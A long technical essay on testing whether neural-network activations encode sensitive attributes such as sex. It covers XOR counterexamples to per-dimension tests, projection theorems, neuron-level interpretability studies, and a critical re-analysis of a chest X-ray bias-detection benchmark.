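Testing every pair of dimensions would detect XOR, but XOR extends to any number of dimensions. Let X₁, …, Xₖ be independent fair coin tosses, and let A be 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. This function is called parity, and XOR is the case k = 2.

Suppose k dimensions are independent fair coin flips, and A is whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Any k − 1 of the dimensions are jointly independent of A, because the remaining flip is equally likely to make the total odd or even, but all k together determine A. With k = 3, every test of single dimensions or pairs would fail to detect the dependence, even one that used a neural network to examine each pair. A layer of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples, so checking ever larger groups soon becomes impractical.

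### The correction to the 2020 theorem

The error in Shen's 2020 consistency claim comes from the paper's first theorem, which states that two vectors with a fixed number of dimensions are independent if and only if no coordinate of one depends on any coordinate of the other. The XOR table is a counterexample to this theorem. Neither activation alone depends on sex, but the pair does. If the pair were independent of sex, the probability of drawing a woman with both activations equal to 0 would be 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, but there are no such women in the table.

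The 2020 paper also assumes that the coordinates within each vector are independent. The theorem fails even under this assumption, since X₁ and X₂ in the XOR example are independent coin tosses. The permutation test's false positive guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the theorem.

The revised paper limits the consistency claim to cases where at least one pair of coordinates is dependent. XOR has no such pair, so the largest distance correlation tends to zero even though the whole vectors are dependent. This is why larger samples didn't help in the simulation.

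The original equivalence holds under stronger assumptions. If the dimensions are mutually independent among women and among men, the single-dimension distributions determine each group's joint distribution, so any difference between the groups must appear in at least one dimension. The power calculations in the previous section rely on this assumption. The equivalence also holds if the activations are jointly normal in each group with the same covariance matrix, because the groups can then differ only in their means.

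### Projections that reveal the dependence

An analyst could examine the activations in infinitely many directions, and the single dimensions are only p of them. A projection is a weighted sum w₁X₁ + … + wₚXₚ, and each choice of weights gives a direction. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that the distributions of all the projections determine the distribution of the whole vector. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) states the result for two distributions, which are identical if their projections onto every line have the same distribution. So if activations depend on sex in any way, at least one projection has a different distribution in women and men.

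The proof uses characteristic functions. A vector's characteristic function is the average of exp(i(t₁X₁ + … + tₚXₚ)) as a function of the weights t₁, …, tₚ, and it determines the vector's distribution. Its value at any given weights depends only on the distribution of the projection t₁X₁ + … + tₚXₚ. If every projection has the same distribution in women and men, the two characteristic functions are equal, so the vector has the same distribution in both groups.

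For XOR, the projection X₁ + X₂ determines sex, because it is always 1 for women and either 0 or 2 for men. Almost any other projection also works. With weights w₁ and w₂, the score is w₁ or w₂ for women and 0 or w₁ + w₂ for men. These pairs of values match only if one of the weights is zero, so the only uninformative directions are the two that the maximum test examines.

The average of X₁ + X₂ is 1 in both groups, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss does no better than a constant. But a linear rule that guesses "man" when X₁ + X₂ is above 1.5 and "woman" otherwise does beat chance. It is right for every woman and half of the men, or 75 per cent of patients. This doesn't contradict the result in *LEACE*, because the number of classification errors is not a convex loss.

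Fraiman and colleagues also describe a stronger version of the theorem for activations whose extreme values are rare enough, which includes all bounded activations. Under this condition, if the distributions in women and men differ, the directions in which they agree have zero measure, so the distributions differ in a randomly chosen direction with probability 1. *Weak convergence from projected laws on a positive-measure set of directions* (2026) discusses a version with a weaker condition on the moments.

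The difference can still be too small to detect. Suppose a layer has 4,096 binary dimensions, where two form an XOR pair and the rest are independent coin tosses. A projection with equal weights on all 4,096 has a variance about 0.1 per cent larger in men than in women. Even a single test at the 5 per cent level would need about 32 million patients to detect this half the time. Tests that use projections therefore depend on choosing good directions.

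For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal, Fraiman and colleagues prove that p(p + 1)/2 well-chosen directions are enough to distinguish two distributions, and that fewer are not always enough. The single dimensions and the sums of all pairs form one such set, which contains about 8.4 million directions for 4,096 dimensions. In the normal example above, with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6, the sum X₁ + X₂ has twice the standard deviation in women that it has in men. None of these sums reveals the parity of three coins, because its distribution is not elliptical. Without an assumption about the distributions, no finite list of directions is always enough, even if one of the two groups is exactly normal.

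Later layers of a network compute projections of earlier ones, so a dependence that leaves no trace in the single dimensions of one layer can leave one in the next. For XOR, a rectified linear unit (a common type of unit) can output X₁ + X₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. This output is 0 for every woman and 1 for half of the men. Its correlation with sex is 0.58 in absolute value, which is large enough for the maximum test to detect with 100 patients, even among 4,096 dimensions.

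## Do real networks keep an attribute in a few dimensions or in many?

The answer depends on the coordinates used to record the activations. For example, suppose two dimensions are independent and have equal spread, and women and men differ by d = 1 in the first and not at all in the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new dimensions (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2, and women and men differ by d = 0.71 in both. The rotation spreads the same information over two dimensions.

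The effect is much larger in a layer of 4,096 independent dimensions. The table is for 1,000 patients, with a total separation between women and men of D = 2 throughout.

| Coordinates | Largest d | Power of maximum test | Power of sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis points along the difference | 2.0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Axes rotated at random | about 0.12 | 31% | almost 100% |
| Axes rotated to spread the difference evenly | 0.031 | 20% | almost 100% |

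The last row is the evenly spread layer from the power calculations. The same layer can therefore be evenly spread or have a single very strong dimension, depending on the coordinates. To reach 80 per cent power, the maximum test needs about 40 patients in the first row and about 4,200 in the last.

A whole-vector distance correlation is the same in all three rows, because rotation preserves straight-line distances. An ordinary linear probe does equally well in each row, because every weighted sum of the new coordinates is also a weighted sum of the old ones. The sum test is unaffected here only because the dimensions are independent and have equal spread. Rotation can also reveal a nonlinear encoding such as XOR, because rotating X₁ and X₂ by 45 degrees makes their informative sum, X₁ + X₂, a coordinate, up to scale.

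An analyst who knows the attribute can always rotate the layer's coordinates so that the whole difference in means lies on one axis. It therefore only makes sense to ask whether an attribute is concentrated in a few dimensions if the coordinates were chosen without using the attribute.

### Coordinates that a network provides

Most language models are transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are usually called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's values and applies a nonlinear function to it.

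Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain why this last step matters. A function that acts on each neuron separately does not commute with rotation. For example, suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate by 45 degrees, apply the function and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The network's behaviour therefore depends on its neuron axes, so single neurons are more likely to be meaningful. The residual stream has no such axes. Apart from details of normalisation, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same outputs. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect features to line up with its coordinates, except through quirks of training.

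A single neuron can also spread an attribute across the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. If that vector has no zero entries, a neuron that responds only to feminine words slightly shifts every coordinate of the stream when it fires. An auditor could then find one dependent dimension among the neurons and 4,096 in the stream.

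Another choice is principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image network, principal components give more complete and understandable explanations of the activations than neurons do, because the network's representations are distributed across neurons.

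Principal components can help greatly when neurons share noise. In the earlier example with X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U, where U had a standard deviation of 30, neither dimension had a correlation with A above 0.033. The second principal component is almost exactly proportional to X₁ − X₂, and its correlation with A is above 0.999. But components can split a signal that one neuron carries. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.1 and only one depends on sex, with d = 0.3, each component has d of about 0.21.

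A sparse autoencoder provides a fourth set of coordinates. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The strengths of these directions are called latents, and most are zero for any given input. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 65,536 latents, for example, raises the maximum test's cut-off only from 4.37 to 4.94 standard errors. The rarity of each latent matters more than this increase. A latent that fires in 2 per cent of women's documents and none of men's has a correlation of only 0.10 with the author's sex, so the maximum test would need about 2,400 documents to detect it half the time.

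### Why researchers stopped trusting neurons

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were poor units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works best when the features rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere. Each feature involves several neurons, which also contribute to other features.

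Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition using sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to at most k neurons. A sparse probe with k = 1 is close to a maximum test, since both search for the single most informative neuron. They studied more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In early layers, it found features that several neurons shared. For example, three neurons each fired for the phrase "social security" and for many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. A maximum test would probably flag all three, but an engineer who took them for "social security" neurons would be wrong about most of what they do.

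In middle layers, some neurons seemed devoted to a single kind of context, such as French text or code in the language Go. The study also found individual neurons that coded for a person's gender. Facts about people, including gender and occupation, tended to be encoded in fewer neurons in larger models. Other features took up more neurons in larger models. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

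A good sparse probe may use fewer neurons than the number that depend on the attribute. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may leave out important neurons that are redundant with those already chosen. To save computing time, their main methods first kept only the neurons with the largest differences in means. This marginal screen would tend to discard suppressors and XOR pairs before the probe could use them.

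### Do most neurons have one job?

Recent work suggests that single neurons are much easier to understand than they seemed. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined the evidence that had persuaded the field otherwise, some of which he helped produce. He now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that the two images share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

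In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He cautions that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on what counts as one job. Among the sceptics quoted in the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

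Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately matters for a dependence test. If positive activations mark one topic that is more common in women's documents and negative activations mark another, the two effects can cancel in the mean. The groups then differ only in the spread of their activations, which Pearson's correlation misses.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two topics that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the same word, "John", in both cases.

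In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations at each token.

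inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share of active neurons kept rises from 7.8 to about 18 per cent once the count includes a block of neurons that their test had left untouched.

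None of this shows how many neurons depend on a sensitive attribute, because a neuron can represent one clear concept and still be only weakly related to sex. Suppose each of 1,000 independent neurons detects a different topic, and each topic appears in 6 per cent of women's documents and 4 per cent of men's. The best guess of an author's sex from any one neuron is right 51 per cent of the time, but the best guess from all 1,000 is right about 93 per cent of the time. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

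### Neurons selected for gender

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, searched the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for ones specific to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral wording. Their larger data set had 6,880 training sentences per category, each with one gendered or neutral term and at least one matching pronoun. They compared each category with the other two on three measures:

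- d, the standardised difference in mean activation, with a default threshold of 0.5.
- The difference in the log-odds that the neuron is active, with a threshold of 0.7, which means that the odds are about twice as high.
- The difference in mean activation relative to the mean in the other two categories.

A neuron also had to be active on at least 8 per cent of the category's tokens and to score highest for that category. The paper reports that the selected neurons were typically less than 0.5 per cent of the total. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 0.5 per cent would be about 2,300. The selected neurons were mostly in early layers, especially in Qwen.

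| Data set | Llama 3.1, share in first 6 of 32 layers | Qwen 2.5, share in first 6 of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (6,880 training sentences per category) | 47.3% | 78.4% |
| Smaller (1,114 training sentences per category) | 41.1% | 90.8% |

This is evidence that some neurons are strongly related to gendered wording, but the share is small partly because of the thresholds. If we treat the sentences as independent and average each neuron over a sentence, a maximum test on the larger data set could detect a d of about 0.08 among all of Llama's neurons, which is about a sixth of the 0.5 threshold. A neuron with d between these two values would depend on gender but would not be counted.

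Pooling all tokens also favours neurons that stay active throughout a sentence. If a neuron fires equally strongly on two feminine words in a 19-token sentence and never fires otherwise, it identifies feminine sentences perfectly, but its d across all tokens is about 0.49, just under the threshold. And because every sentence contains explicit cues, early neurons may respond to the words "she" or "actress" themselves, as You et al. suggest. The result is therefore weaker evidence about where a model would keep the gender of a person whom the text never labels.

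### Neurons selected for social bias

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied stereotypes in three models across English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They covered seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion and age, and selected neurons in two ways.

The first method uses activation probabilities. For each neuron, it records how often the activation is above zero for each kind of biased sentence and for neutral text, then rescales these frequencies to add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly the frequencies are spread. A neuron counts as a gender-bias neuron, for example, if its entropy is low and its frequency is highest on gender-biased sentences. The neutral text came from Wikipedia, which differs from the biased sentences in style as well as content, so this method could also select neurons that respond to writing style.

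The second method starts from a sentence with a missing word, such as one about who is "too sensitive". It measures the gap between the model's probabilities for the stereotyped answer, "women", and the alternative, "men". It then raises one neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the gap. Gamboa and colleagues preferred this method because silencing the neurons it selected reduced biased answers more. They kept the top 500 neurons for each language and each kind of bias.

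| Comparison | Share of the 500 neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two languages | 6.6% to 30.6% |
| Two kinds of bias | 11.4% to 80.8% |

In Llama, the 500 neurons selected for Chinese and the 500 selected for Filipino have 60 in common (12 per cent). Two random selections of 500 would share about half a neuron on average, or about nine if both came entirely from the last two layers. The models therefore reuse some neurons across languages, although most of each list is specific to one language.

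Filipino usually had the lowest overlaps, which the paper links to the language's small share of the training data. Another possible reason is that the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those in the other languages covered all seven kinds of bias.

Few of the gender-bias neurons appear to be specific to gender. On average, 35 to 44 per cent of them, depending on the model, were also on the list for each other kind of bias. The study also cannot show how many neurons matter, because its method would list 500 whether the true number was 50 or 50,000.

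Most of Llama's bias neurons were in its last two layers, whereas about half of the gender neurons that You and colleagues found were in the first six. The two studies selected neurons differently. Selecting neurons by their response to gendered words favours layers close to the input, while selecting them by their effect on the next word favours layers close to the output. A maximum test is closer to the first approach because it measures dependence on the attribute rather than effect on the answer.

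### Gender spread across a Dutch model

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, ran something close to a per-dimension scan on the residual stream. They trained a Dutch version of BERT on about 26 million words from 508 books, then recorded the model's final 768-dimensional vector for up to 200 occurrences of each word in 60 gendered pairs. They fitted linear classifiers to predict from these vectors whether a word was male or female, and tested them on held-out words.

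| Dimensions used | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|
| All 768 | above 92% |
| The best one, number 211 | above 77% |
| All except number 211 | above 92% |

Removing the best dimension barely changed accuracy, so the model has no single gender dimension. Four other dimensions also classified fairly well on their own. Some of the best dimension's 77 per cent accuracy will be luck, because it is the highest of 768 results. But with about 120 words, the best of 768 dimensions unrelated to gender would reach only about 65 per cent.

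This encoding is far from evenly spread. If activations are normally distributed, dimension 211's accuracy of 77 per cent corresponds to d = 1.5, and the full classifier's 92 per cent to D = 2.8. If that separation of 2.8 were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would have d = 0.10. Four independent dimensions as good as number 211 would be enough to match the full classifier. Even if we count only the words as independent cases, number 211 would have a z-score of about 8, twice the maximum test's cut-off. The test would easily detect gender in this layer, though it might miss many of the weaker dimensions.

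Recall, the share of a group that the classifier labels correctly, also differed between male and female words. It was high for male words in many single dimensions but varied much more for female words. This would happen if male words had similar activations and female words were more scattered, in which case the groups would differ in spread as well as in mean.

The Dutch result doesn't contradict the findings from Llama and Qwen. Klein and colleagues measured coordinates of the stream, where there is little reason to expect concentration, while You and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinearity, where there is more reason to expect it. The models, languages and definitions of gender also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the coordinates. Isolating it would require scanning both sets of coordinates in the same model with the same texts.

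### Do autoencoder latents concentrate an attribute better?

Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo superposition, so an attribute spread over many neurons might occupy a single latent. But their advantage over neurons is uncertain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder latents. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with ordinary probes across 113 classification data sets and found no consistent advantage for the latents.

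One reason may be feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. They found a latent that fired for words beginning with S but failed to fire for "short". A more specific latent for "short" fired instead and also encoded the word's first letter. Training favors this because using one latent instead of two makes the description sparser. Similarly, a latent for female people could fail to fire on "actress" because a latent for that word already includes the information. A maximum test might still detect the general latent, but an auditor who monitored only that latent would miss some of the cases it seems to cover.

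*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes each feature as a sparse combination of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, related features reused the same combinations. A concept can therefore be spread across more than one neuron but still involve only a small group.

In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels evidently help classifiers find information that the selected neurons miss.

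### Circles and exclusive-or

Some features in language models need more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Pearson's correlation can miss an attribute that a network represents as a circle, but distance correlation can detect it. Suppose an analyst numbers the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, and one dimension is highest on Thursday and falls off equally on either side. Its Pearson correlation with the day number is exactly zero. Its average still changes from day to day, so its distance correlation is positive, and so is its Pearson correlation with a 0/1 column for Thursday.

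Features that combine several others also usually correlate with individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might represent a living female footballer through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. If the three properties were independent and each held for half of the people, having all three would correlate at 0.38 with each property. The parity of the same three neurons would have zero correlation with each.

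Language models seem to compute exclusive-or (XOR). In early 2024, Samuel Marks reported that linear probes on a Llama 2 model could often recover the XOR of two properties that the model had no obvious reason to combine. But an XOR that a linear probe can recover must correlate with at least one coordinate. The maximum test misses an XOR when the activations encode both properties but no later step has combined them.

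There are few clear published examples of that kind. The closest is the chest X-ray model MedCLIP, where a small neural network predicted sex far better than a linear probe did, but the distributions of single dimensions might still differ between the sexes in spread or shape. Exact independence also requires a balance that there is no obvious reason to expect training to maintain. In the XOR example, suppose X₂ equals 1 for 55 per cent of patients instead of half, while X₁ stays evenly split. The absolute correlation between X₁ and sex is then 0.10, which a maximum test over 4,096 dimensions would detect about half the time with 1,900 patients.

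## What have per-dimension tests found in real networks?

No published study appears to apply Shen and Dong's maximum test to a network's activations. The nearest evidence comes from two research groups that used older statistics to test chest X-ray networks one dimension at a time. Their results are relevant because the decision rule can be almost the same. If an auditor applies a Bonferroni correction and flags a layer when any dimension is significant, the decision depends only on the smallest p-value, so the procedure is a maximum test with a slightly stricter cut-off.

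### Tests on a few principal components

Glocker and colleagues took this approach in the 2023 study that obtained an AUC above 0.90 for sex from a disease detector. Besides training probes, they reduced the activation vectors to principal components and compared patient groups on the first few with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each group, this test computes the share of patients whose value lies below x, and takes the largest gap between the two groups over all x:

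K = max over x of |F_women(x) − F_men(x)|.

The test can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in mean.

The same group's follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), examined a foundation model, a network trained on a very large dataset so that others can build on its activations. Ten of twelve comparisons between sex or race groups showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four of twelve in the model it was tested against.

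Testing only three or four principal components lowers the Bonferroni cut-off, which is 2.5 standard errors for four tests and 4.1 for 1,024 dimensions. But principal components are ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and this variation may have nothing to do with sex. In the earlier example with X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U, the second component identifies sex almost perfectly, while the first has a correlation of only 0.017 with sex. An analyst who tested only the first component would need about 14,000 patients to detect a difference in means half the time.

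The four significant results in the comparison model don't show that it contains less information about sex or race than the foundation model. Each model has its own components, and an attribute missing from the first three may be obvious in the tenth. The number of significant tests is also a poor measure of how large the differences are.

This matters more as samples grow. Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 scans from CheXpert. With 19,000 women and 19,000 men, for example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is significant at the 5 per cent level once the gap K exceeds 0.014. For bell-shaped activations, this corresponds to d = 0.035, and guessing a patient's sex from such a component would be right at best 50.7 per cent of the time. An auditor with that much data should report d or K for each component alongside the p-value.

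### A benchmark of many detectors

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on original dimensions rather than components. It presents software that combines more than 20 methods for finding sensitive attributes in embeddings, the activation vectors a network produces for whole images or texts. The paper benchmarks 13 methods that need only these vectors and their labels, including a probe and a per-dimension test.

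MIT Critical Data's *Statistical Testing*, part of the software's user guide, describes the default per-dimension test. A Mann-Whitney test in each dimension compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the member of the first group has the larger activation. The software then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 per cent. Like Pearson's correlation, this test can miss a dimension where the two groups have the same centre but different spreads.

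The benchmark used four sources of data:

- Synthetic vectors with 128 dimensions, where the researchers shifted a few dimensions between two groups by a known amount.
- CheXpert, with 2,000 X-rays processed by seven networks.
- MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays, with about 1,491 images processed by four networks.
- CelebA, with 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces processed by one network, ResNet-50.

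For the X-rays, Cajas and colleagues tested sex, age (under 60 or not) and race. The table compares the per-dimension test with the probe. Each synthetic row summarises ten runs with 1,000 cases, and the shift comes from the paper.

| Data | Per-dimension test flagged | Probe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no shift | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Synthetic, shift of 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Synthetic, shift of 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
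| CheXpert, sex | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| CheXpert, age and race | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and race | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CelebA | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The per-dimension test gave positive results on pure noise and on faces, but never on chest X-rays. It was also negative in all 15 analyses restricted to patients with the same diagnosis, which used 194 to 933 images each.

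### The synthetic results

In the synthetic runs, the per-dimension test identified exactly the shifted dimensions at every shift of 0.2 or more. MIT Critical Data's *Reproducing Paper Results* reports that five dimensions were shifted.

This result, with all five shifted dimensions found in all ten runs, would be practically impossible with a difference of d = 0.2. With 500 cases in each group, the expected z-score in a shifted dimension would be about 3.1, below the Bonferroni cut-off of 3.5 for 128 dimensions. The test would find about a third of the shifted dimensions, and only slightly more with Benjamini-Hochberg.

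The likely explanation is that the groups differ by twice the stated amount. Cajas and colleagues describe shifting the dimensions by "±δ", which could mean adding 0.2 in one group and subtracting it in the other. That would make the difference d = 0.4, and the test would find more than 99 per cent of the shifted dimensions. The probe's results also fit this explanation. If five dimensions differed by 0.5, even an ideal classifier would be only 71 per cent accurate, so a probe with the 70 per cent threshold mentioned in the paper could hardly have flagged all ten runs. If this is right, the benchmark doesn't show how the test performs on differences smaller than 0.4.

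It also favours per-dimension testing by concentrating the shift in a few independent dimensions. If the same total separation were spread evenly over all 128 dimensions, each would have d = 0.08. A Mann-Whitney test with a Bonferroni correction would then flag the layer in about 70 per cent of runs, but would identify little more than one dimension on average.

The four false alarms in ten runs are harder to explain. When no dimension depends on the attribute, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 per cent should flag at least one dimension in only about 5 per cent of runs. Four or more false alarms in ten runs would then occur in about one in a thousand benchmarks. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from 12 to 74 per cent, is above the expected 5 per cent.

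Leaving out the correction wouldn't produce this result either. With 128 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, almost every run would contain at least one false positive, so the test would have flagged all ten runs.

### What counts as a detection?

Whether to flag a layer must therefore depend on something other than whether one dimension is significant. The user guide's scales use the share of dimensions that are significant, but they disagree. On the statistical testing page, a share below 5 per cent means low risk, while the limit is 10 per cent in MIT Critical Data's *Detection Methods Overview* and *Quick Start*. The sample report in *Quick Start* describes a layer with two significant dimensions out of 100 as having no significant shortcuts.

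Neither scale matches the benchmark if the correction is applied first. Five of the 128 dimensions is 3.9 per cent, which is low risk on both scales, but the benchmark counted these runs as detections.

The synthetic results would fit a rule that flags a layer when more than 5 per cent of its dimensions are significant before any correction. With 128 dimensions, that means seven or more, which would happen by chance in 46 per cent of runs, close to the observed four in ten. With five shifted dimensions, about six others would also pass by chance, so nearly every run would be flagged. The list of named dimensions could still be perfect if the software applied the correction before producing it.

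This is only a reconstruction, and it cannot explain the chest X-ray results. A rule that lenient would have flagged at least some of the 33 combinations of network and attribute in the X-ray tests, even if the activations had been pure noise.

### Is the silence on X-rays a lack of power?

The chest X-ray networks clearly encoded sex, so the tests' failure to detect it is not evidence of independence. When a linear probe works, at least one dimension must correlate with the attribute. The correlations may have been too small to detect with 1,500 to 2,000 images.

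The strongest case for comparison is RAD-DINO, a network trained on radiology images. On MIMIC-CXR, a probe for sex using its 768-dimensional activation vectors reached an F1 score of 0.990. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. If women and men are about equally common, 0.990 corresponds to about 99 per cent accuracy, which requires the groups to be D = 4.65 standard deviations apart.

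Spreading this separation across many dimensions cannot by itself explain why the test found nothing. Even if the separation were spread evenly over 768 independent dimensions, the arrangement that is hardest to detect one dimension at a time, each dimension would have d = 0.17 and, with 1,491 images, an expected z-score of 3.2. About 160 dimensions would pass the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.0, and nearly nine in ten would pass the default Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

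Noise shared across dimensions may be part of the reason the probe found sex when per-dimension tests did not, since only the probe can cancel it. But to explain all nine cases in which this happened, the noise would have to mask sex in every dimension, across networks with different designs and training.

A difference in how the benchmark counted detections seems more likely. Another of the 13 methods, the geometric detector, shows the same pattern. It looks for directions along which the groups differ. It flagged every run of synthetic noise with 256 or more dimensions but never flagged the chest X-rays, for which MIT Critical Data's *ShortKIT-ML* lists vectors with 512 to 2,048 dimensions. That page also lists separate scripts for the synthetic, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and CelebA benchmarks, so their settings could differ. Rescaling the activations can't be the cause for the per-dimension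 test, because the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the values.

The lack of flags is even more surprising if the sample contains repeated scans of the same patients. According to MIT Critical Data's *ShortKIT-ML Benchmark Data*, the CheXpert sample consists of the first 2,000 images in the order the data arrived. If that order follows the patient numbers, the images come from perhaps 670 patients, and treating them as 2,000 independent cases should produce more flags. Unless the researchers kept all of each patient's scans in either the training or the test data, the probe could also score better than it should by recognising patients it had already seen.

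The benchmark doesn't report the number of significant dimensions or the largest d for each network, and this omission is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Reporting both figures would settle most of the question. The researchers have published the activation vectors, although access to the MIMIC-CXR data requires credentials. At the speed quoted earlier for distance correlation, a maximum test of 768 dimensions with 2,000 images would take about eight seconds using the chi-square formula. An analyst would first need to combine each patient's scans.

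### Why the test detected sex in faces

The three successes on CelebA may be a single result. Cajas and colleagues paired the label "male" with blond hair, heavy make-up and attractiveness, using "male" as the sensitive attribute each time. The per-dimension test takes only the activations and the group labels as input. If the script passed "male" as the group label in all three cases, the test compared the same two groups on the same activations three times.

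That one result can still be compared with the CheXpert results, because ResNet-50 was also one of the seven networks tested there and its vectors had 2,048 dimensions on both datasets. The most obvious difference is the sample size. With equal groups and a Bonferroni correction, a comparison of means has a 50% chance of detecting a single dimension with a standardized difference of d = 0.19 in 2,000 images, or d = 0.08 in 10,000. The test would usually detect dimensions with differences between these two values on CelebA and miss them on CheXpert.

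Faces probably also produce larger differences because, as Cajas and colleagues point out, gender is visually prominent in them. One detector that relies on a classifier's training behaviour flagged all three CelebA comparisons and nothing on the X-rays. They attribute this to stronger encoding in faces.

Repeating the test on 2,000 randomly chosen CelebA images, with the same code and settings, could separate the two explanations. If the test still flagged sex, sample size could not be the main reason for the difference. Running the CheXpert script on the CelebA activations would show whether the settings matter. Until someone runs these checks, comparing the face and X-ray results doesn't establish how much more concentrated sex is in one than in the other.

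### Is race encoded nonlinearly?

In Cajas and colleagues' tests, the probe often found sex but never race, while several other detectors flagged race on every network. They infer that race is encoded in a weaker, more distributed or nonlinear form, and warn that an audit based on linear probes could wrongly clear a model. They present their explanation of why this happens as a hypothesis.

The MedCLIP results showed that the warning is sound in general, but most of the detectors that flagged race give little support to the claim about nonlinearity. There were 11 combinations of network and X-ray collection.

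| Detector | Flagged race | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias direction | 11 of 11 | Fired on all synthetic noise |
| Sufficient input subsets | 11 of 11 | Fired on all synthetic noise |
| Demographic parity | 10 of 11 | Fired on all synthetic noise |
| Frequency | 10 of 11 | Fired on all synthetic noise with 512 dimensions |
| Clustering | 11 of 11 | Also detects ordinary differences in means |
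| Intersectional | 8 of 11 | Combines race with other attributes |
| Equalised odds | 6 of 11 | Measures a classifier's errors, not the form of the encoding |

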